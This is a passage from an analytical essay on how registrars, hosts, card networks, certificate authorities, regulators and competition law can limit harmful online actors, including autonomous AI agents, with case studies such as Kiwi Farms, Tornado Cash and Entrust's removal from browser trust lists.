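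The registrar eNom suspended 825 domains, which were two-thirds of the listed names registered with it but less than 6% of the whole list. 91% of the listed domains had never been with eNom. Owners of the suspended names did lose what they had built up in them, such as a good position in search results, which moving to a new name doesn't restore.

Registrars also had little time to act. Liu and colleagues cite a study of one spam network that used its domains for less than six days on average. A registrar that takes a week to respond to a complaint suspends a name the spammer has already stopped using.

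### The attempt to remove Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is an internet forum whose members have organized harassment campaigns against individuals. In August 2022, a Canadian transgender activist began a public campaign for technology companies to stop serving the site, after a false police report had sent armed officers to her home. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson had been collecting the forum's posts for years, so they could measure what followed (*No Easy Way Out*, 2023).

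Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks that flood it with traffic, at first argued that dropping a customer over its content would set a bad precedent. It dropped the forum on 3 September. A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, took over and withdrew two days later. A third protection company, DiamWall, withdrew on 15 September. All three maintained that policing content was not their job, yet within 12 days they had all refused to protect the forum. Their refusals were closely correlated because each company in turn came under the same public pressure.

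Network operators then began rejecting traffic to the forum too. Only about 15 companies run the top tier of networks that carry traffic between all the others, and at least four of them did this at times. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

The forum came back after both outages. Its owner found other routes and eventually hosted it at a company he had founded himself. By the end of 2022, daily posts, active users and traffic had each fallen by about half. The number of posts on a rival forum didn't change significantly, which suggests that the fall wasn't part of a wider decline in such forums and that members hadn't moved to the rival. Some members had switched to the messaging service Telegram during the outages, but most of that activity faded when the forum returned.

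About 87% of the forum's casual members left, compared with half of its most active ones. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they couldn't tell whether halving its activity had protected anyone.

Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all cut off Kiwi Farms in 2016, and the forum kept growing. The spam sellers depended on payment services, but losing them made little difference to the forum because nobody needs a card to read or write a post.

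The people behind the 2022 campaign lost interest before the forum's owner did. Their Twitter posts peaked at nearly 900 a day and fell below 100 within a few weeks. When the forum came back, hardly anyone was still pressing companies to refuse it. The software maker in the spam case kept up its efforts because it had sales to protect.

Some providers with few alternatives were also reluctant to refuse service. The site's version on the Tor network, which hides where a site is hosted, used a security certificate from Harica, a Greek organization. In May 2023 Harica announced that it would revoke the certificate, but it postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only two organizations issued certificates of that kind. Harica hesitated because its refusal would have had a greater effect than a refusal by any single host.

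### Refusals that only cause a delay

The Ethereum blockchain adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and different participants take turns to propose the next one. If a participant refuses a transaction, it waits for the next participant. Suppose that participants who refuse it produce a share c of all blocks. The average wait, in blocks, is then:

1 / (1 − c)

If half the blocks exclude the transaction, the average wait is two blocks, or 24 seconds. At 90% it is ten blocks, or two minutes, and at 99% it is 100 blocks, or 20 minutes. As with the repeated applications discussed earlier, there is no limit on the number of chances, and a new one comes every 12 seconds, so under this formula only a refusal by everyone stops the transaction.

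A real test began in August 2022, when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum and other blockchains that makes transactions harder to trace. At the time, many participants got their blocks through relays, which pass on ready-made blocks, and several relays promised to exclude transactions that broke the sanctions. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022), a survey of the market for building blocks, found that sanctioned transactions waited a median of 14.93 seconds, compared with 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones, an increase of about 68% but only six seconds.

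*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay, including those that had promised to comply with sanctions, let through some transactions that violated them. The largest gaps followed updates to the sanctions list. Unlike a card payment, which can be reversed through a chargeback, a transaction on a blockchain is permanent, so one relay's mistake is enough to defeat the refusals of all the others.

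Even so, people used Tornado Cash much less under sanctions. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found a large and lasting fall in transactions and in the variety of users on the three blockchains it examined. Activity recovered only partly after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Users' fear of breaking US law, or of holding money that an exchange would later refuse, probably caused that fall, since a six-second delay can't explain it. If so, the sanctions worked mainly by discouraging users and the people they dealt with, while the companies that handled the transactions barely delayed them.

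An agent that pays through x402 also depends on a blockchain, but a refusal by a few of its participants would probably do little to stop the agent. Circle, which can freeze the USDC that these payments use, is much harder to replace.

### When a refusal lasts

A refusal at one layer of infrastructure limits an agent only if the agent's activity depends on that layer. A refusal by card networks can hold for an agent that buys from ordinary shops. It does nothing about an agent that publishes misleading pages or floods a company with messages, since neither has to pay through a card network. The scarcest layer those agents need may be hosting, which is still fairly easy to get, or access to the particular site the agent is bothering.

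A single provider's refusal is enough when an agent needs that provider in particular. If Amazon blocks an agent looking for a lamp, the agent can go to another shop, but an agent that has to check an Amazon order can't. Limits on access to an existing account therefore tend to hold better than limits on finding a new supplier, although a provider can enforce them only against agents it detects.

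If an agent can use any provider, whether a limit holds depends mostly on how many willing and accepted substitutes there are. If each of the 14 hosts in Stripe's catalogue independently had a 95% chance of refusing an agent, the agent would still find a willing one about half the time. With the three card networks in ChatGPT Wallet, it would find one 14% of the time, and a usable one less often at the many shops that don't take all three. The 95% is an assumption to illustrate the difference in scale, since nobody has measured how often such companies refuse agents.

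A deployer can also become its own provider, as the owner of Kiwi Farms did. Someone with a spare computer can run an agent at home, but nobody can set up a private card network that ordinary shops will accept. This difference between hosting and payment is probably sharper than the difference in how many companies offer each.

Speed matters because a refused customer comes back. If a service lasts u days before the provider shuts it off, and replacing it takes r days, the customer operates for this share of the time:

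u / (u + r)

A spammer whose domain names each last six days and take ten minutes to replace can operate more than 99.8% of the time. A seller whose bank accounts each last 30 days and take 14 to replace can operate 68% of the time. If complaints lead the bank to close each account after ten days, that falls to 42%. A seller who keeps a spare account ready avoids the gap, but has to pay for the spare and may lose it too.

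How quickly a network closes accounts also determines whether it is worthwhile for a seller to open a new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller makes $10,000 a day and loses $200,000 in fees and held-back revenue whenever an account closes. An account then has to last 20 days to pay for itself. The seller would still profit if the network closed each account after 30 days, but would go out of business if it closed them after 15.

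By this measure, hosting limits on agents are weak. Cloudflare's temporary accounts are very easy to replace, and an agent that loses one loses at most an hour's work. A shopping agent that loses Visa's certification has a problem closer to the spam seller's, because its maker has to satisfy Visa again or persuade shops to accept something else.

For a limit to hold, somebody also has to keep complaining. Brand owners pursued counterfeit software because it cost them sales, and merchants complained about agents' virtual cards because of the fees. The victims of a scam page that an agent has put online are scattered, and few will follow the page from one host to the next. Even a layer with few providers may not stop an activity if nobody has a lasting interest in making those providers refuse.

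The companies that refuse also need some power over those that don't. A card network can fine a bank that takes on bad merchants, so those merchants can't rely on a lax bank for long. No registrar could do that to another registrar. The owner of Kiwi Farms needed only one network that would carry his traffic.

How many providers must refuse depends on what the limit is for. A spending cap that 19 of 20 hosts apply will prevent most accidents, because a deployer who never meant to spend $5,000 has no reason to look for the twentieth host. The same cap will do little to stop someone who wants an unrestricted agent. Casual members of Kiwi Farms gave up far more readily than committed ones, so careless deployers will probably give up more readily than fraudsters.

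When providers share rules, harmful agents have a harder time getting around a refusal, but a harmless agent refused by mistake has nowhere else to go. Suppose each of three providers wrongly refuses 5% of harmless agents. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only about one harmless agent in 8,000. If they rely on the same faulty blacklist, all three will refuse one in 20.

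## What can stop providers from undercutting one another

No web host can make its rivals require a person at sign-up. In payments, though, a few card networks can discipline the many competing banks that recruit merchants, because those banks all need the networks' acceptance. Website certificates work in much the same way, and their history shows in detail how such policing happens and what it depends on.

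### Browser makers and certificate authorities

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that it has reached the right site. The bank supplies a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks the applicant before issuing one. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) says that visitors can see a warning or an error page if neither the browser nor the user's own settings trust the authority that issued the certificate.

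Certificate authorities have incentives like those of the New York garages. Websites choose and pay the authority, but their visitors are harmed if it vouches for an impostor. An authority can also please its customers by being slow to revoke (cancel) faulty certificates. Industry rules allow it 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, and customers have to install replacements within that time. In one case Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recorded that eight customers of the authority Entrust had resisted immediate revocation, some because they had frozen changes to their systems at the end of the year.

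In 2024 Entrust's leniency cost it its place on the browsers' lists:

1. After an outside alert, Entrust discovered that about 26,668 of its extended-validation certificates, which vouch for an organization's legal identity, lacked a required link, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024).
2. Entrust knowingly went on issuing faulty certificates for a time and was slow to revoke them. Mozilla considered the original errors relatively minor and the response much worse. It asked for a full report by 7 June.
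3. Entrust delivered the report on time. Participants in Mozilla's public mailing list compared it with promises that Entrust had made in 2020, including one to plan revocations within the deadlines, and found that it repeated several of them.
4. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. After a short postponement, the last acceptable date of issue was 11 November.
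5. On 31 July Mozilla made the same decision with a cut-off of 30 November, as Wilson (2024) announced in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*.
6. In January 2025 Entrust (2025) announced that it had sold its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo.

The browser makers rejected only new Entrust certificates, so no site stopped working overnight. SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* explains that this method lets old certificates expire within 398 days of being issued, because browsers reject any that are valid for longer. An Entrust certificate issued on Chrome's last acceptable day would have expired by mid-December 2025. SSLMate thinks a different kind of cut-off would have caused less trouble.

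A website that used Entrust could get its next certificate from one of many other authorities. This made the sanction easier to use, since nearly all the lasting harm fell on Entrust. By contrast, Harica hesitated over Kiwi Farms, which had only one other authority to turn to. Browser makers can also impose lesser penalties. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions limits on which of an authority's certificates Chrome accepts.

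### What the threat of removal achieves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient revocation would earn an authority an extra $5 million and that its whole business is worth $100 million. Leniency then pays only if the chance of removal is below 5%. If the business is worth only $6 million, leniency pays whenever the chance is below 83%. The threat of removal therefore works best on established companies, so a browser maker has to examine newcomers before adding them to its list.

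Even an established company may not take the threat of removal seriously. Entrust received a warning in 2020 and was still missing deadlines four years later. Its removal doesn't show how many other certificate authorities became more careful, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the threat.

Entrust also found a way to keep serving customers through an agreement with another authority, SSL.com. Entrust would vet applicants, while SSL.com would check who controlled each domain and issue and revoke the certificates. Mozilla supported this because SSL.com would be responsible for any incident. If Entrust vetted applicants carelessly, SSL.com would risk its own place on the list.

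Browser makers have fairly good reasons to police certificate authorities. They don't need revenue from the authorities, and a false certificate would deceive their own users. They also have a reason not to be too strict, because blocking working sites annoys those users. On Mozilla's mailing list, the software developer Mike Shaver argued that an authority's main duty is to the web's users, not to its customers. Another participant doubted that the authority's shareholders would agree. That disagreement matters less because browser makers can stop trusting certificates from an authority that pleases only its customers.

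### Card networks and acquirers

Acquirers compete to sign up merchants, and one that does few checks can win merchants that others turn away. The card network can notice this without inspecting each merchant, because cardholders' banks report fraud and disputes to the network, whichever acquirer signed up the merchant.

Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program, which took its present form in 2025, combines these reports into a ratio for online payments:

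(fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

Suppose an acquirer's merchants settle a million online payments in a month, with 3,000 fraud reports and 4,500 disputes, which together equal 0.75% of payments. Under the thresholds Visa published in 2025, an acquirer is above the normal standard at 0.5% and excessive at 0.7%. Visa can then charge the acquirer for fraudulent and disputed payments, and the acquirer can pass the charge on to the merchants responsible or drop them.

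This approach bases penalties on results and lets the acquirer choose its methods. An acquirer keeps the savings if it finds a quicker check that works as well as the old one, but pays for the resulting fraud if it drops a check without replacing it. The approach would also suit agent hosting, where providers have been replacing human steps with caps and nobody outside a provider knows how well its caps work.

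The ratio exaggerates some harm and misses other harm. One stolen-card purchase can count twice, as a fraud report and as a dispute. If an agent buys the wrong lamp and the cardholder disputes the charge, the dispute counts even if she loses, so a shop with many agent customers could look riskier than it is. The ratio also leaves out harm to anyone who isn't a party to the payment. For counterfeit goods, for example, the networks relied on brand owners to make test purchases and complain.

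Networks don't have a pure interest in safety either, since they earn fees on payments that later turn out to be fraudulent. They act mainly because banks and merchants pressure them.

### Who could police hosts and identity issuers

An enforcer must control something that providers need, be able to see which of them cause harm, and have a reason to care. No company clearly meets all three conditions for agent hosting, but there are better candidates to enforce limits on identity providers.

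| Possible enforcer | What it could withhold | Why it might care | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, over hosts in its catalogue | Easy sign-up and payment for new customers | Payment fraud and its own reputation | It earns more when agents buy, and hosts can sign up customers without it |
| Browser makers, over hosts | Access to a host's pages without a warning | Scam pages deceive their users | A warning does nothing about agents that publish no pages |
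| Cloudflare, over identity issuers and browsing platforms | Trusted status at the sites it guards | Site owners can leave if it admits bad agents | It also sells hosting and browsers to deployers |
| Card networks, over shopping agents | Certification and agentic tokens | Banks and merchants complain about losses | They have no hold over agents that don't pay by card |

Browser makers already warn people about individual pages they believe are fraudulent. They could also warn about every page on a domain that a careless host shares among its free users, but this would hurt everyone with an honest page there as well as the host. After Google's decision on Entrust, existing certificates kept working, which gave websites time to move. Such a gradual sanction would be too slow to stop a scam page that lasts 40 minutes.

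Cloudflare's position in identity is closer to a browser maker's. It could, for instance, tell Browserbase that sites will stop trusting Browserbase's signatures unless it names the customer behind each request and removes those who cheat. To do this, Cloudflare would need shops to report bad agents, much as banks report bad payments, because a signature alone doesn't show that an order was fraudulent. Shops would need some assurance that honest agents wouldn't be punished for ordinary returns.

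It is less certain that Cloudflare bears enough of the harm to deter it from loosening limits. A shop that loses $60 to a dishonest agent won't change its security service over one order. Cloudflare would notice only if many shops complained or a large one threatened to leave. The card networks have an advantage because disputes reach them automatically.

### Making providers pay

Liability changes a provider's choice directly by raising the share of the harm it bears. In the earlier example with four hosts, raising that share from 4% to 25% was enough to keep them all strict. Liability also leaves each provider free to choose the cheapest safeguard that works.

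US officials haven't settled who should pay when an agent misuses a bank account. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that a senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary of the Treasury, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorized transfer. She declined to take a position, citing unanswered questions and still-developing technology. In September, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold AI companies liable for what they build.

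Bessent's approach would give AI developers a reason to make agents that resist hidden instructions and make fewer mistakes. It would do less to stop a host from dropping its sign-up check, since the developer, not the host, would pay for the resulting harm. It could even make the host less careful, because safer agents would do less harm. Better training also only partly solves the problem of deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster using an agent to put up a scam page.

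Making hosts liable has its own problems. Victims may never identify the host, and a start-up with $200,000 in the bank can't pay for $5 million in losses, so the threat of a judgment above $200,000 doesn't deter it any further. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer has a reason to inspect a host before covering it. But a host that had to pay for all the harm its customers caused would probably reject many harmless customers, especially new ones with no track record.

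### Who pays the checker

Some checks fail because the company being inspected hires the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, certain factories had to submit a private auditor's report on their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system. Auditors in this system didn't depend on the factories for work, because the researchers assigned them at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

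Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives, not from choosing better auditors.

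The factories' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories differ), mostly because the dirtiest factories cut back. This matters for agents because accurate checking does little good unless it also changes what the people being checked do.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements. Someone copying only the payment system might get a smaller effect.

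When deployers choose and pay the issuers of agent identities, the issuers are in a similar position to Gujarat's old auditors, whom the audited firms chose and paid. A group of large shops could instead pay issuers from a shared fund, assign each new agent to an issuer at random, and have someone else repeat a sample of the checks. Random assignment would prevent deployers from taking their business to the most lenient issuer. Suppose a full check costs $5 and repeating it costs another $10. If the group repeats one check in 20, the average cost rises to $5.50. That is cheap for an agent that will shop all year but too expensive for one that makes a single small purchase.

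Someone has to set up the fund and act on the results. A government regulator in Gujarat could punish factories, but a group of shops could only turn agents away. Any shop that stayed outside the group could still admit all of them.

### Shared standards such as x402

Cloudflare and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, announced the x402 Foundation in September 2025 to encourage the use of the x402 payment protocol. A body like this can set a minimum level of protection by building it into the protocol. In x402's usual form of payment, the agent's wallet signs the amount, the recipient and the authorization's expiry time. A facilitator processing the payment couldn't raise it from $1 to $2 to please a seller, because the signature would no longer match.

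The protocol doesn't require a person's approval or a daily spending cap. The foundation could add a standard way for wallets to show that they enforce a cap, but this would restrain deployers only if sellers refused payments from wallets that didn't show this. Sellers of cheap data have little reason to refuse payments with no risk of a chargeback.

A shared protocol also makes providers easier to swap. A deployer who dislikes the spending limit in one company's wallet can connect another wallet and keep buying from the same sellers. If two of four hosts would relax a limit when 40% of customers can move, all four might relax it when 80% can, as happens in the earlier example at a cost of 15. A standard can protect the features it includes while increasing competition over everything it leaves out. Standard-setters who care about a limit should include it before many sellers adopt the protocol,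 because changes become harder after that.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

A law can impose the same limit on every provider, so none of them loses customers to a domestic rival by complying. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require US providers of cloud infrastructure, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would need to collect some information from every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

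The proposal followed an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. Another part, which covered reporting foreign customers who train powerful AI models, relied on a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025, so the proposal did not restrain the hosts that were making it easier for agents to sign up.

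The proposal would probably have covered Cloudflare's temporary accounts, because its definition of a cloud service included free and trial offerings on which customers can run software of their choosing. But it also let the department exempt a provider with an adequate programme against abuse, so a host might have kept its temporary accounts by showing that its caps and monitoring worked. The government would have had to judge whether they did.

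A rule that applied only in the United States would leave foreign hosts free to take the customers American hosts turned away, since someone who wants an untraceable web page doesn't much care where the server is. Tencent's EdgeOne, for example, already lets people publish without signing up.

The EU's NIS 2 directive puts a similar duty on another part of hosting by requiring member states to make domain registries and registrars collect and verify registrants' details. But a page at an address the host owns needs no new domain, so this duty wouldn't cover an agent using a temporary account.

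### The Comptroller's framework for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has gone further for US national banks, though it has not issued a rule. On 4 November 2026 it published the framework that puts autonomous payment agents in the highest of four risk tiers. The framework (OCC, 2026) uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", and groups sixteen subjects under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

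The framework's main idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the software is. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under the framework, a person who merely clicks "approve" doesn't provide real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The reviewer needs the skill, information and authority to stop the agent. By that standard, some of the approval screens described earlier may be weak limits even though they require a person to respond.

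The OCC's AI framework creates no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says an examiner can't formally demand a correction just because a bank departs from the framework. But banks are still liable if their AI breaks existing law, and they know an examiner may ask about their controls.

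The framework mostly concerns AI that banks use themselves, so it applies more directly to JPMorgan's Smart Cash than to Meta's Muse. According to Morrison Foerster, it mentions outside agents under resilience, where a bank may plan for agents that reach it through the bank's own channels. The framework doesn't cover Stripe, Coinbase or Cloudflare, since they aren't national banks. If examiners made banks much stricter, some agents' payments would probably move to companies that the OCC doesn't examine.

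According to PYMNTS, examiners may ask whether a bank's contracts specify who pays when a supplier's AI causes harm. A bank that expects this question has a reason to demand compensation terms from its suppliers. Many technology companies sell to banks, so a non-binding document could shift some liability to companies outside the OCC's reach.

### Laws that force access open

Some laws limit how strict a provider can be. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives Americans a right to their own financial data. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that would have made banks share this data for free, through dedicated interfaces, with third parties that customers authorized.

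According to National Law Review, bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB began reconsidering the rule in August 2025 and sent a new proposal to the White House for review a year later. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the agency planned to lift the ban on fees. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fee rules. As of early November, the agency had still not issued a final rule.

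The reconsideration also covers who counts as a customer's authorized representative. If the final rule includes agents, or the companies that run them, a bank couldn't refuse to share data with an agent just because the agent might recommend a better savings account. The customer could act on that advice herself, but the rule wouldn't necessarily give the agent a right to move her money.

National Law Review suggests that fees would give banks an economic incentive to admit agents through an official interface. Fees would probably cover the cost of running the interface, but they are unlikely to make up for lost deposits. If an agent persuades a customer to move $10,000 out of an account that pays no interest, and the bank has to replace the money at 3%, the bank loses $300 a year. Few people would pay that much for a data connection. A bank that could set its own fee might choose a high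 one to keep agents out.

The EU's main counterpart, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), goes further. Since 2018 it has required banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment account and start payments from it, if the customer agrees. The bank can't require a contract with the company first, and it can refuse access only for justified, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorized use.

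PSD2 pairs this access with rules on who bears the losses. If such a company starts a payment that the customer didn't authorize, the bank must refund the customer first and can then recover the money from the company if it was responsible. To get a licence, the company must have insurance or an equivalent guarantee, which addresses the risk that a start-up can't pay. The UK adopted much the same system before it left the EU.

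PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, gives no right of access to an agent that logs in with its user's password. To get that right, the agent would have to work through a licensed company that identifies itself to the bank. That company would have a reason to limit the agent, because it might have to repay the bank for unauthorized payments. It is less clear what happens when the customer authorized an agent in general terms and the agent chose badly, since the directive was written for a person who approves each payment.

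### When refusing together is illegal

Competitors that agree to keep a limit can break competition law, even if they mean well. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of US dress designers, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, holding that companies couldn't combine in this way to suppress copying, even if copying itself was unlawful.

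US courts have since become more willing to weigh the reasons for some joint refusals, particularly when the companies lack market power. That helps little here, because a joint refusal is most effective when the companies have market power. If AWS, Microsoft and Google agreed to reject every agent without a verified owner, they would exclude customers that smaller hosts want and might be accused of protecting their own agent products. EU law can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers if it is no more restrictive than necessary and leaves enough competition.

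Browser makers reduce this risk by deciding separately. They and the certificate authorities agree on minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but DigiCert, a certificate authority, explains that the forum doesn't decide which authorities to trust. Google and Mozilla announced their decisions on Entrust a month apart and chose different cut-off dates. Shaver asked Mozilla why it hadn't used Google's date, which would have been simpler for websites. Separate dates were inconvenient, but one would expect them from companies that decide independently.

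Hosts could divide the work in the same way. An industry body could define what a reliable identity check involves and publish which issuers had failed it, and each host could decide what to do. Leaving that decision to each host makes the arrangement somewhat less effective, because one host may decide to accept everybody.

The same distinction applies to banks. FedScoop reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, argued in a blog post that agents shouldn't yet have access to financial accounts. The group may say so publicly, and banks that reach the same conclusion separately aren't breaking the law. An agreement among banks to keep agents out until the agents' makers paid for access would be much harder to defend legally. A law requiring the limit would remove most of this difficulty, since banks wouldn't need to agree on one themselves.

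### What gatekeepers can do to lawful users

A company with the power to exclude careless providers can also exclude rivals. Google runs a certificate authority, so it competes with companies that Chrome can ruin. No evidence suggests that this influenced the decision on Entrust, which Mozilla also reached after a public discussion. Google's removal of Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in 2025 drew more criticism, including a complaint in Security Magazine that Google had given no explanation. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* does cite reduced confidence in the two companies' reliability and a rule that an authority's value to users must exceed its risk, but that rule is broad enough to leave Google a lot of discretion.

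Similar questions would arise if Cloudflare judged identity issuers while promoting cloudflare.pay, or if Visa certified agents that wanted to pay through Mastercard. Judges find it harder to abuse their position when they publish their criteria, let outsiders inspect the evidence and give the company being judged a chance to reply. Entrust received all of these protections to some degree. These steps also take time, and Entrust kept issuing browser-trusted certificates for months after its failures became public.

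The dispute over games in 2025 shows what can happen without such a process. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop processing payments for games that depicted rape and incest. In July Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, removed some adult games and banned content that might violate the rules of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them. Itch.io, a smaller shop used by many independent developers, gave developers no warning before it hid all its adult games from search, including games the campaign hadn't objected to.

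Nobody took responsibility for the result. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restriction, and it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the network's brand. Both statements could be true, because a network's rule reaches a shop through an acquirer and a processor, and each can interpret the rule more cautiously than the company before it.

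That caution makes commercial sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop earns its acquirer $2,000 a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that the shop's products lead to a $500,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $5,000 a year, so the acquirer does better to drop the shop, even though a penalty is unlikely. A shop that accepts harmless agents could lose its payment service for the same reason if acquirers came to see agents as risky. A network could reduce this risk by penalizing acquirers only for proven harm, or by making them give reasons when they drop a lawful shop.

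The OCC, a US bank regulator, recently found what it considers problematic "debanking", meaning the refusal of banking services to lawful customers, at nine large national banks, according to Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*. Those findings don't concern agents, but a bank that closed customers' accounts for using agents, instead of blocking the agents, might now have to explain that to the OCC.
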